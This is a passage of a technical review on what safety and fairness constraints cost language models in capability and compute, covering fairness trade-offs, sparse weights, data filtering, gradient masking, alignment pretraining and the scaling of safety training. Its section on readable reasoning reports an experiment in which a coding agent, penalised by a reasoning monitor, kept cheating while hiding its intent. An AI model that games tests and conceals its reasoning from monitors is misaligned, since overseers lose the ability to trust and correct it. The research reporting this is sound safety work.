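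A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a cautious margin of error. With n test cases, the measured accuracy is within

δ = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. For 95 percent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.4 points with 10,000. With 100 cases it is almost 14 points. In the earlier example of three models, B passed 80 of 100 safety trials and C passed 70, which is too small a difference to establish that B is safer. Separating two such results by this formula would take about 740 trials for each model.

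Putting an interval around the frontier itself is harder, because the frontier describes the best possible model. A trained model provides a bound on one side, since the best possible model must do at least as well on accuracy and fairness. Bounding the other side would require showing that no model could do better, which a trained model cannot establish. Taufiq and colleagues estimate how far their model falls short by training a few more models separately and widening the interval to include any that do better. Two extra models were usually enough, and they changed only 2 of 12 curves. This side of the interval is still less secure, because all the models might miss the same better solution.

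The intervals revealed weaknesses in published methods. About 45 percent of the results from adversarial training, a popular technique, fell outside the interval on the worse side, as did 21 percent of those from Agarwal and colleagues' method.

Another way to find the limit is through theory. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses information theory to characterize the frontier for separation, another name for equal error rates. Such frontiers can be unattainable in practice. On a standard dataset about adult incomes, Taufiq and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried reached an earlier theoretical frontier.

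### Is the baseline good enough?

The largest check on fairness methods is *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). It tested whether elaborate methods improve on postprocessing, a simple method that leaves training unchanged and then sets a different cutoff score for each group. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, with 50 random choices of settings for each of 20 combinations of model and method on each dataset.

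"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared methods at different levels of fairness, requiring exactly equal error rates from postprocessing but only approximately equal rates from other methods. They also built the methods on models of different quality. Suppose method P starts from a model with 80 percent accuracy and ends at 78, while method Q starts from 84 and ends at 81 with the same fairness. P appears to lose less accuracy, 2 points rather than 3, but Q is the better choice. Measured from the best available baseline of 84 percent, P loses 6 points and Q loses 3.

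Cruz and Hardt made the methods comparable by "unprocessing" each constrained model. They reset its cutoffs to maximize accuracy without regard to fairness, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then postprocessed the model that had the highest accuracy after unprocessing. On all five of their main tasks, which used US census data, its frontier matched or beat that of every other model.

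Some constrained models were more accurate on test data than the unconstrained ones, so the constraints appeared to improve accuracy. This may be partly because fairness methods can use far more compute. The slowest took about ten times as long to train as the model it started from.

Unprocessing rarely carries over to structural safety constraints, because adjusting cutoffs cannot restore missing documents or remove noise from a model's training. Researchers should still compare the constraint with the alternative that loses the least capability at the same level of safety, since in fairness research a simple adjustment after training did as well as years of more complicated proposals. But Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data, and their method requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, so an equally simple substitute may not exist for a safety constraint on a language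 model.

### A large cost in one setting, almost none in others

Two well-known studies of practical decisions reached opposite conclusions, although both avoided the problem of unequal baselines by applying group-specific cutoffs to an existing model's scores.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues examined which defendants to detain before trial. Using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. If 30 percent of defendants are detained, choosing the riskiest would prevent the most violent crime, but it would mean detaining 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. It would also mean detaining 32 percent of the black defendants and 14 percent of the white defendants who were not later arrested for a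 violent crime.

They then looked for the cutoffs that would prevent the most crime while satisfying a fairness criterion and still detaining 30 percent of defendants.

| Fairness criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
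| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Low-risk detainees are people whom the unconstrained rule would have released. With separate cutoffs, a court detains some of them while releasing riskier people from the other group, which causes the extra crime. The figures are averages over 100 random train-test splits of the data, reported without margins of error.

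Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs that offer help to a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador;
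- assistance for 1,000 classroom fundraising projects on the website DonorsChoose.

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of people selected who needed help. They defined fairness as equal recall, meaning that people in need had the same chance of selection in every group. Before any adjustment, recall was 50 percent higher for white people than for others in the Kansas program, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250 percent. They chose cutoffs that equalized recall in one period and tested them on the next, as an agency would have to do. The disparities shrank greatly, while precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings.

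None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84), but that doesn't prove the loss was zero. The El Salvador result is especially uncertain because it covers few time periods. The observed changes were small, which is better evidence that little was lost. Even so, a 1-point loss in El Salvador would mean offering support to 100 students who did not need it instead of 100 who did.

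The studies do not contradict each other, because they used different criteria and selected different shares of people. The Florida rule detained 30 percent of defendants, while the program in El Salvador could support only about 3 percent of students. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a short list helps because people in need are common just above and just below a high cutoff, so swapping a few names between groups barely changes precision. They also expect larger losses when the model predicts much better for one group than for another. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the list in the Kansas program, precision hardly changed at any length.

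Neither study supports a general figure for how much fairness reduces accuracy. The loss in capability from a short optimization horizon probably varies just as much between tasks, so a developer should measure it on tasks like those the finished model will do.

### When the yardstick is wrong

All these estimates assume that the test labels are right. In the earlier example, the employer's records show 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. But group B could really have had 50 as well, with prejudiced managers marking 20 of them as unqualified. In that case, one model might copy the managers' judgments while another hires the 50 qualified people in each group.

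| Model | Correct decisions according to the records | Correct decisions in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 200 | 180 |
| Hires all qualified people | 180 | 200 |

Fairness raises accuracy by 10 points, but in the records it appears to lower accuracy by 10. MONA's loan experiment had the same structure, since its labels rewarded using an applicant's nationality.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) demonstrated this reversal in *Unlocking Fairness* by simulating bias. They resampled the COMPAS records so that the groups reoffended at the same rate, treated the resulting labels as the truth, and then biased some of them. Classifiers trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but the fairer classifiers were more accurate when tested on the unbiased labels.

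The result depends on the assumption that the groups have the same true rates. When Wick and colleagues left out the resampling that equalized those rates, fairness lowered accuracy even on the original labels when the simulated bias was small, and raised it only once the bias was large enough. According to the NeurIPS summary of the reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas despite finding its experiments lacking. The experiments show that label bias can create an apparent cost, but not how much of any real estimate it explains.

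*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument, assuming that the labels are correct and that the bias is in the information the model receives. In its example, half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the second group.

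The most accurate pass marks are then 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other group. At those marks, the exam fails 2.3 percent of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7 percent in the other. Lowering the second mark to 2 makes these rates equal, but it raises the share of unqualified people who pass in that group from 6.7 to 15.9 percent, and the group's overall error rate from 6.7 to 9.1 percent. If unqualified people in that group also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be the most accurate, and the group's error rate would be 2.3 percent.

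Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal set of data, on which the fair rule is optimal, always exists. Since it exists whether or not the real data are wrong, its existence is no evidence that they are. With the exam as it is, an employer using the fair rule would still hire more unqualified people. Dutta and colleagues also prove a more practical theorem, that collecting extra information about a group makes its members easier to classify if, and only if, it helps predict the right answer beyond the information the model already has.

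Biased labels could also affect the bail estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that police may arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same crimes, which would make white defendants look safer than they are. They consider this less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial makeup of people arrested for it agrees with victims' reports. Biased arrests are therefore unlikely to explain all of the estimated increase.

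A developer who dislikes a measured capability cost can always blame the test, so that claim needs evidence. The employer can get it by re-examining only the 20 applicants on whom the two models disagree. When the models make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so correcting that applicant's record would not change the difference in their accuracy. For language models, researchers could give careful graders a random sample of answers from the constrained model and the baseline, without revealing which model wrote them. The sample should include questions on which the models score equally, because two programs can pass the same tests when only one of them works.

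## What have other structural constraints cost?

Other structural constraints on language models carry penalties ranging from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute, with sparse weights at the high end. Withholding text on one subject does little damage to performance on unrelated subjects, though it can hurt performance on neighboring ones. Researchers have described the penalty for readable reasoning more than they have measured it.

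### Sparse weights

In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron (a unit that computes one number from many inputs) connects to a great many others. Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, removed most of these connections by adding one operation to ordinary training:

1. Take a normal training step, which may change any weight, including those that are currently zero.
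2. In each weight matrix (a table of the weights that connect one set of neurons to another), keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, gradually lowering the share of weights to keep over the first half of training, until the model is as sparse as intended.

A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough, so the set of active connections can keep changing during training. Every experiment covered a range of learning rates, and sparser models needed higher ones.

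The team measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They froze every other component at its average value, so that it carried no information about the specific example. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining components. One sparse model closes quotations almost perfectly with 12 components and 9 connections.

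At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. When the researchers removed only a circuit, performance on its task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

People can't always understand a circuit just because it is small, so the team spent about a day of a researcher's time studying each of three circuits. To determine how many brackets should close a list, one circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause an error. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

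Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used another method to check whether sparsity makes models easier to interpret. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 0.4 percent in a dense model. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, most nonzero weights still lack a short explanation that passes this test.

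Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense model. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. Training for longer on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer who tries to recover lost capability this way loses some interpretability. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

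### Why sparse models stay expensive

A model with so few nonzero weights needs more compute because AI chips can't efficiently skip multiplications by zero, even when they make up 999 of every 1,000. The chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip must either multiply blocks that consist almost entirely of zeros or use the slower hardware.

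At those peak speeds, the slower hardware would finish sooner if fewer than about 6 percent of the weights were nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it did so only below 1 percent, probably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Their sparsest models are well below that threshold, so skipping zeros could make them run faster.

Training is harder to speed up. Choosing which weights to keep requires calculating how every weight should change, including those that are zero. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, and the models learned less well when the team discarded most of these averages. Training also starts with a dense model, so the early steps save nothing.

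A chip designed for sparse models would still be at a disadvantage, because the wiring needed to carry each weight separately from memory to where it is multiplied would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. This is why Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. Their argument rules out parity, but not a multiplier below 100. Many neurons in the current models stop responding to any input during training, and the team expects better methods to reduce that waste.

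A developer might also get some of the benefit of sparsity while deploying a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed one understandable component of the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model's behavior shifted in the expected direction. The dense model keeps all its capability, though the developer must also train the sparse one. The team tested this on only two simple tasks, and the effect was weaker on one of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe another compromise, by Drori (2026), which attaches a dense output layer to a sparse core and loses less capability than a fully sparse model.

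### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once appears to reduce capability much less than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and let only the K most active neurons in each layer pass on a signal. In their main model, K was 8 out of 8,192.

To score interpretability, a language model described when a neuron was active and then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its guesses were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50 percent.

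The dense model reached that loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the constraint required layers eight times as wide. The other weights did not grow. The compute multiplier is about 6, counting six operations per weight per token and excluding the weights that encode the vocabulary.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, and fitted the loss with

L = 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

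where M is the width of the layers relative to the model's internal dimension. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent. To cancel that increase, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

Widening can only go so far, because 23 percent of the neurons in the widest and sparsest model were almost never active. The models were also tiny, each was trained once, and their text was unusually simple. The multiplier of 6 is not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' estimate, because it applies to making neurons readable, while theirs applies to making the connections between neurons readable, which is a stronger result.

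### Filtering out single tokens

When developers withhold data on a dangerous subject, a high compute multiplier on that subject is a success, and only the multiplier on other subjects counts as a capability cost.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Their token filter works in four steps:

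1. Use the internal features of an existing language model to label the tokens in a sample of text as medical or not medical.
2. Train a small classifier on these labels.
3. Run the classifier over the whole pretraining dataset.
4. Either ignore the new model's prediction errors on the flagged tokens, or also replace those tokens with a placeholder so that the model never reads them.

Filtering individual tokens spares a lot of harmless text. When the researchers classified whole documents instead, they flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. The document filter also missed medical sentences in documents about other topics.

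For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens produced a multiplier of more than 7,000 on medical text, while filtering documents produced one of about 30. The larger figure is less certain than it looks because it relies on extending the curve below the smallest baseline. The baselines had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and each had training data in proportion to its size, so compute grew with the square of the number of weights. The largest baseline therefore took nearly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A baseline that took only 1/7,000 as much as the largest would have about 22 million weights. The filter still almost certainly worked, since the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

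Token filtering caused little unintended loss of capability. It slightly lowered scores on biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. Answers to everyday requests got very slightly worse, in a comparison based on one training run per method. Rathi and Radford also found that stricter filters raised the loss on nonmedical text. They report these effects as test scores and losses, and they calculate no compute multiplier for the subjects they wanted to keep. A slight drop in score on a small model could correspond to a noticeable amount of compute, so "no visible effect" is a weaker result than a multiplier close to 1.

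These scores don't show how filtered models respond to questions about subjects they haven't learned. Asked how adults get botulism, one blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. A developer would want the model to decline such questions. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the baseline did, despite knowing less about medicine, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering seems to leave models able to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, but they were worse than the baseline at telling one medical field from another. A developer therefore could not easily have such a model refuse questions on one withheld subject and attempt another.

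### Confining knowledge and then deleting it

If a filter misses dangerous text, the model learns from it. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues tested, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. The model still trains on the dangerous text, but the method steers what it learns from that text into a small set of weights that the developer later deletes.

Their model had 254 million weights, and the subject to remove was biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens in its training data, the English Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They then treated each article in one of three ways:

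- On articles labeled as biology, training could change only the reserved weights.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, training proceeded normally.

At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table converts their percentages into compute multipliers.

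| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes biology | 20 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Filter that also removes neighboring subjects | 25 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Gradient masking | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

The biology column shows the intended loss, and the other two show unintended losses. Every method reduces capability in neighboring subjects, because models also learn some medicine and chemistry from biology articles. The strict filter triples the compute for those subjects but adds little to the intended loss in biology.

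Both filters have multipliers below 1 on general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on other articles during the steps that filtering saved. A developer who had already used all the good text available would not get this gain.

Gradient masking is the only one of the three that reduced general knowledge, and the effect was small. Shilov and colleagues put it at 5 percent in one place and 6 in another, and attribute it to the extra operations that masking requires. That explanation seems wrong, because they calculated the figure from the finished model's loss, which extra operations would not affect. More likely, the model learned slightly less from each step because biology articles could not improve most of its weights. Slightly better tuning of either model could also change a gap as small as 5 percent.

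In return, the developer gets protection against labeling errors. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. With 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the model ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. The share that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. A perfect filter would make this protection unnecessary, so whether it justifies a 5 percent penalty depends on how many dangerous documents the developer expects to miss.

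Masking could also produce two models from one training run: a full model for vetted users and, after deletion, a restricted one for everyone else. With the standard settings, though, the full model was poor at biology, with a multiplier of about 7 even before deletion. Looser settings reduced this to 1.4 and left general knowledge no worse than the baseline's, but the biology multiplier after deletion was then only about 8, well short of what a plain filter achieves. Offering both versions therefore means accepting a somewhat weaker full model and a less thorough removal.

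### Filtering at a larger scale

The largest of these filtering experiments is still *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights. They observed no loss of ability outside the filtered subject, and running the filter took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter's classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology text, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. It removed more than 8 percent of the training data, or at least 44 billion of the 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues replaced these by repeating other text, apparently without harm. Repetition might do more damage in a run that already repeats its best data many times.

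A developer can also withhold text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems will behave treacherously. Its experiments, also on models with 6.9 billion weights, compare removing text about AI (about 9 percent of the pretraining data) with adding invented documents about AI systems that face temptations and behave well (about 1 percent of the training tokens). Adding documents acts at the same stage as removing them, and developers would have to measure any loss of capability in the same way, though it is not a limit on training in the same sense.

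Each model then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of imagined situations. The ordinary model chose the unsafe action 45 percent of the time, the model without AI text 31 percent, and the model with good examples 9 percent. The last figure fell to 6 percent on questions about topics that the invented documents did not cover. Further safety training narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it.

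The table shows what happened to capability, as percentages of correct answers.

| Pretraining data | General knowledge (MMLU) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| AI text removed | 53 | 65 | 35 | 48 |
| Good examples throughout | 51 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
| Good examples in the last tenth of training | 47 | 58 | 37 | 47 |
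| Good examples only at the very end | 47 | 63 | 36 | 47 |

*Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding examples lowered scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, which it calls minimal. The loss was larger on some tests. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. The ordinary model scored 16 points above that, while the model given good examples throughout training scored only 5 points above it, losing more than two-thirds of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. The two models given the examples late in training lost 6 points on MMLU.

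Much of this may also be noise. Each model took about 20,000 H100-hours to train, so the researchers trained each version only once and cannot say how much the scores vary by chance. They also suggest that the makers of the ordinary dataset had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition would make the scores worse. One run per version at one model size is not enough to firmly claim that the loss in capability is negligible or to estimate a compute multiplier.

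### Readable reasoning

The "monitorability tax" is the capability a developer gives up, or the extra compute it uses, to keep a model's written reasoning useful to overseers.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalized a coding agent whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it planning to cheat. A small amount of this training made the agent more capable and reduced its cheating, but with more training it kept cheating and stopped writing down its intention to do so. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, and so forgo the improvement that such training would have brought. They call this loss a "monitorability tax". It is hard to measure because some of the apparent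 improvement consists of cheating that the second model can no longer detect.

A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a form of the tax that can be measured in compute. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could improve monitorability without losing capability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model needs more compute in total to produce its answers. If, for example, the large model's answers cost 1 cent each and the smaller model's cost 1.5 cents, the tax would add 50 percent to the running cost. It would not appear in a training multiplier, since the smaller model may well take less compute to train.

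The clearest measurement of a constraint on the reasoning itself comes from DeepSeek, which tested a bonus for reasoning in a single language on a model with 7 billion parameters. With the bonus, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. This constraint is mild, because reasoning in one language can still omit the steps that matter to an overseer.

The capability loss could be much larger if models can learn to reason more efficiently in a form people cannot read. A developer who insisted on readable text would then fall behind competitors who did not. The experiments by OpenAI and DeepSeek do not test this, because their baselines also reasoned mostly in ordinary language.

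### The costs compared

In the table below, "multiplier" means compute multiplier. For constraints that withhold knowledge, the cost column covers only the unintended loss. Most of the trends in the last column concern the benefit of the constraint or the conditions for using it, because few researchers have measured the cost at several sizes.

| Constraint | Largest model tested | Cost | Trend with size |
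|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | Gemini 1.5 Flash (size not public) | No loss of intended performance on short tasks; no multiplier | Not measured |
| Privacy noise | 1 billion weights | Multiplier very roughly 1,000 | Multiplier grows once extra compute stops lowering the private model's loss |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Multiplier of 100 to 1,000, in training and in use | Larger models combine lower loss with smaller circuits; trend in the multiplier not measured |
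| Sparse activity | Five layers, tens of millions of weights | Layers 8 times as wide; multiplier about 6 | Not measured beyond wider layers |
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion weights | None observed on unrelated subjects; multiplier of 1.08 to 3 on neighboring ones in a smaller model | Intended loss grows; unintended loss not measured as a multiplier at several sizes |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion weights | Slightly lower scores in biology; no visible effect on more distant subjects | Intended loss grows; unintended loss not measured as a multiplier |
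| Gradient masking | 254 million weights | Multiplier of 1.05 on general knowledge and 1.6 on neighboring subjects | Less knowledge leaks into the remaining weights; trend in the cost not measured |
| Alignment pretraining | 6.9 billion weights | 2 to 4 points on average with added examples; about 1 point with AI text removed | Not measured |
| Readable reasoning | OpenAI's reasoning models (sizes not public) | More compute per answer, or forgone improvement; slightly lower coding scores in DeepSeek's test | Trend in the cost not established |

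## Does the cost shrink or grow with scale?

For most structural constraints, nobody has measured how the capability cost changes as models grow. Behavioral safety training has been studied for longer, and larger models have often lost less capability to it than smaller ones, but the choice of method seems to matter more than size. For myopic training, the trend probably depends on whether overseers improve as fast as the models they oversee.

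### Four possible patterns

Suppose that training with compute C leaves the baseline with a reducible loss of A·C^(−b) and the constrained model with one of A′·C^(−b′). If both have the same irreducible loss, the constrained model matches a baseline trained with compute C′ when

A·C′^(−b) = A′·C^(−b′).

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the compute multiplier:

M = (A′/A)^(1/b) · C^(1 − b′/b).

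The factor (A′/A)^(1/b) does not depend on compute, so the two exponents determine the trend.

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is fixed, so the constraint wastes the same share of compute at every scale and a developer can plan for it.

If b′ is smaller than b, extra compute helps the constrained model less than it helps the baseline, and the multiplier grows. With b = 0.05 and b′ = 0.045, it grows as C^0.1. Even this small difference in exponents raises a multiplier of 2.7 to 11 after a millionfold increase in compute.

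A ceiling appears if the constraint raises the irreducible loss, and its practical importance depends on how far away it is. If the constraint adds g to the irreducible loss, the baseline moves permanently out of reach when A·C^(−b) = g, which happens at

C = (A/g)^(1/b).

Suppose b = 0.05 and the baseline's reducible loss is now 1.0. If g is 0.05, the baseline's reducible loss falls to g at 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, times the present compute, which no developer will ever reach. If g is 0.5, it falls to g at 2²⁰, or about a million, times the present compute.

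If b′ is larger than b, the cost falls to zero as compute grows and then becomes a gain. With b′ = 0.055, a multiplier of 2.7 falls to 1 once compute has grown about 17,000-fold. The cost would also become a gain if the baseline got worse with more training because it learned to hack its reward, but that change would not follow a power law.

The table shows a constraint whose multiplier starts at 2.7. The ceiling row shows the case where the constrained model's loss has already stopped falling, so the multiplier grows in proportion to compute.

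| Pattern | Starting compute | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier (b′ = 0.05) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Growing multiplier (b′ = 0.045) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Ceiling | 2.7 | 270 | 27,000 | 2.7 million |
| Vanishing cost (b′ = 0.055) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

Privacy noise belongs in the ceiling row at budgets developers already use. There are too few measurements so far to place sparse weights or data filtering.

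### The record from behavioral training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a very mild intervention, a prompt, on the longest series of model sizes among these studies. Before each test problem, they placed 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python problems, the prompt made small models do significantly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, with no clear trend by size.

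A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the next step was to test actual training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test. People compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained language models to write answers that the preference model scored highly. This training lowered the average score on seven standard tests for models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. For models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, it raised the average score when questions came without worked examples and left it unchanged when the prompt included a few.

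The switch from a loss to a gain is less impressive than it sounds. Worked examples erased the advantage, so the training may mostly have taught large models to recognize what a question was asking for. On Python problems, a coding model without this training did slightly better than the trained one when given a good prompt. The format of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones, which exaggerated the switch. The human feedback concerned answers written mainly by models with 52 billion weights, so the small models were learning from text unlike their own. Bai and colleagues mention this point only in a footnote, but later work on reasoning models suggests it matters a great deal.

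Reasoning models can lose far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model with 32 billion weights that had learned to reason at length and trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning precedes every refusal. Training on it cut harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent the model had scored before it learned to reason. A dataset with longer and more varied reasoning lowered accuracy only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8 percent of the time. These experiments show that a model well above 10 billion weights can lose nearly half its accuracy, but they don't show a trend with scale because all the models were the same size.

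Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained two sizes of that model on DirectRefusal. Averaged over the three tests that both sizes took, accuracy fell from 67 to 21 percent at 7 billion weights and from 82 to 56 percent at 32 billion. Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text it would never have written, so they had each model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. Accuracy then fell by only 9 points at both sizes, though safety was about 3 points lower. Most of the accuracy loss, and nearly all of its apparent decrease with scale, had come from the mismatch between the safety data and what the models would have written themselves.

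Other data produced the opposite trend. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of another family of reasoning models on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples, and compared the results with its own method. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Safety training | Smaller model | Middle model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | −47 (7 billion) | not tested | −26 (32 billion) |
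| DirectRefusal, rewritten by each model | −9 (7 billion) | not tested | −9 (32 billion) |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 (1.5 billion) | −4.0 (7 billion) | −4.7 (14 billion) |
| Method of Sun and colleagues | +1.5 (1.5 billion) | −0.7 (7 billion) | +0.5 (14 billion) |

The growing loss from STAR-1 is partly a matter of units. Larger models had higher scores to begin with, and as a share of those scores the losses were 5.4, 6.2 and 6.3 percent, which is nearly flat. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.7 points. The small changes in the last row also need care, because that method trains on mathematics and programming as well as on safety. Those extra lessons could hide a loss, and a fair baseline would receive them too. (The method also lowered the general knowledge score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, by 1.3 points.)

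At 7 billion weights, STAR-1 lowered the scores of Sun and colleagues' model by 4 points and those of Xie and colleagues' model by 17. The starting models, training settings and tests all differed, but this gap is much larger than any trend with size in the STAR-1 results. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise finds that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depends more on how it is trained after pretraining than on its scale. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety itself fell as models grew from 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights when they were trained with a standard method on pairs of better and worse answers. Presenting the examples in stages kept safety roughly constant, though with only one run per size.

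### Why structural constraints may behave differently

Bai and colleagues attribute their result to larger models learning new behavior from fewer examples and forgetting less of what they have already learned. Both advantages help when a short stage of training modifies a finished model. They help much less when a constraint shapes pretraining, because a model can't retain a skill that the constraint kept it from learning.

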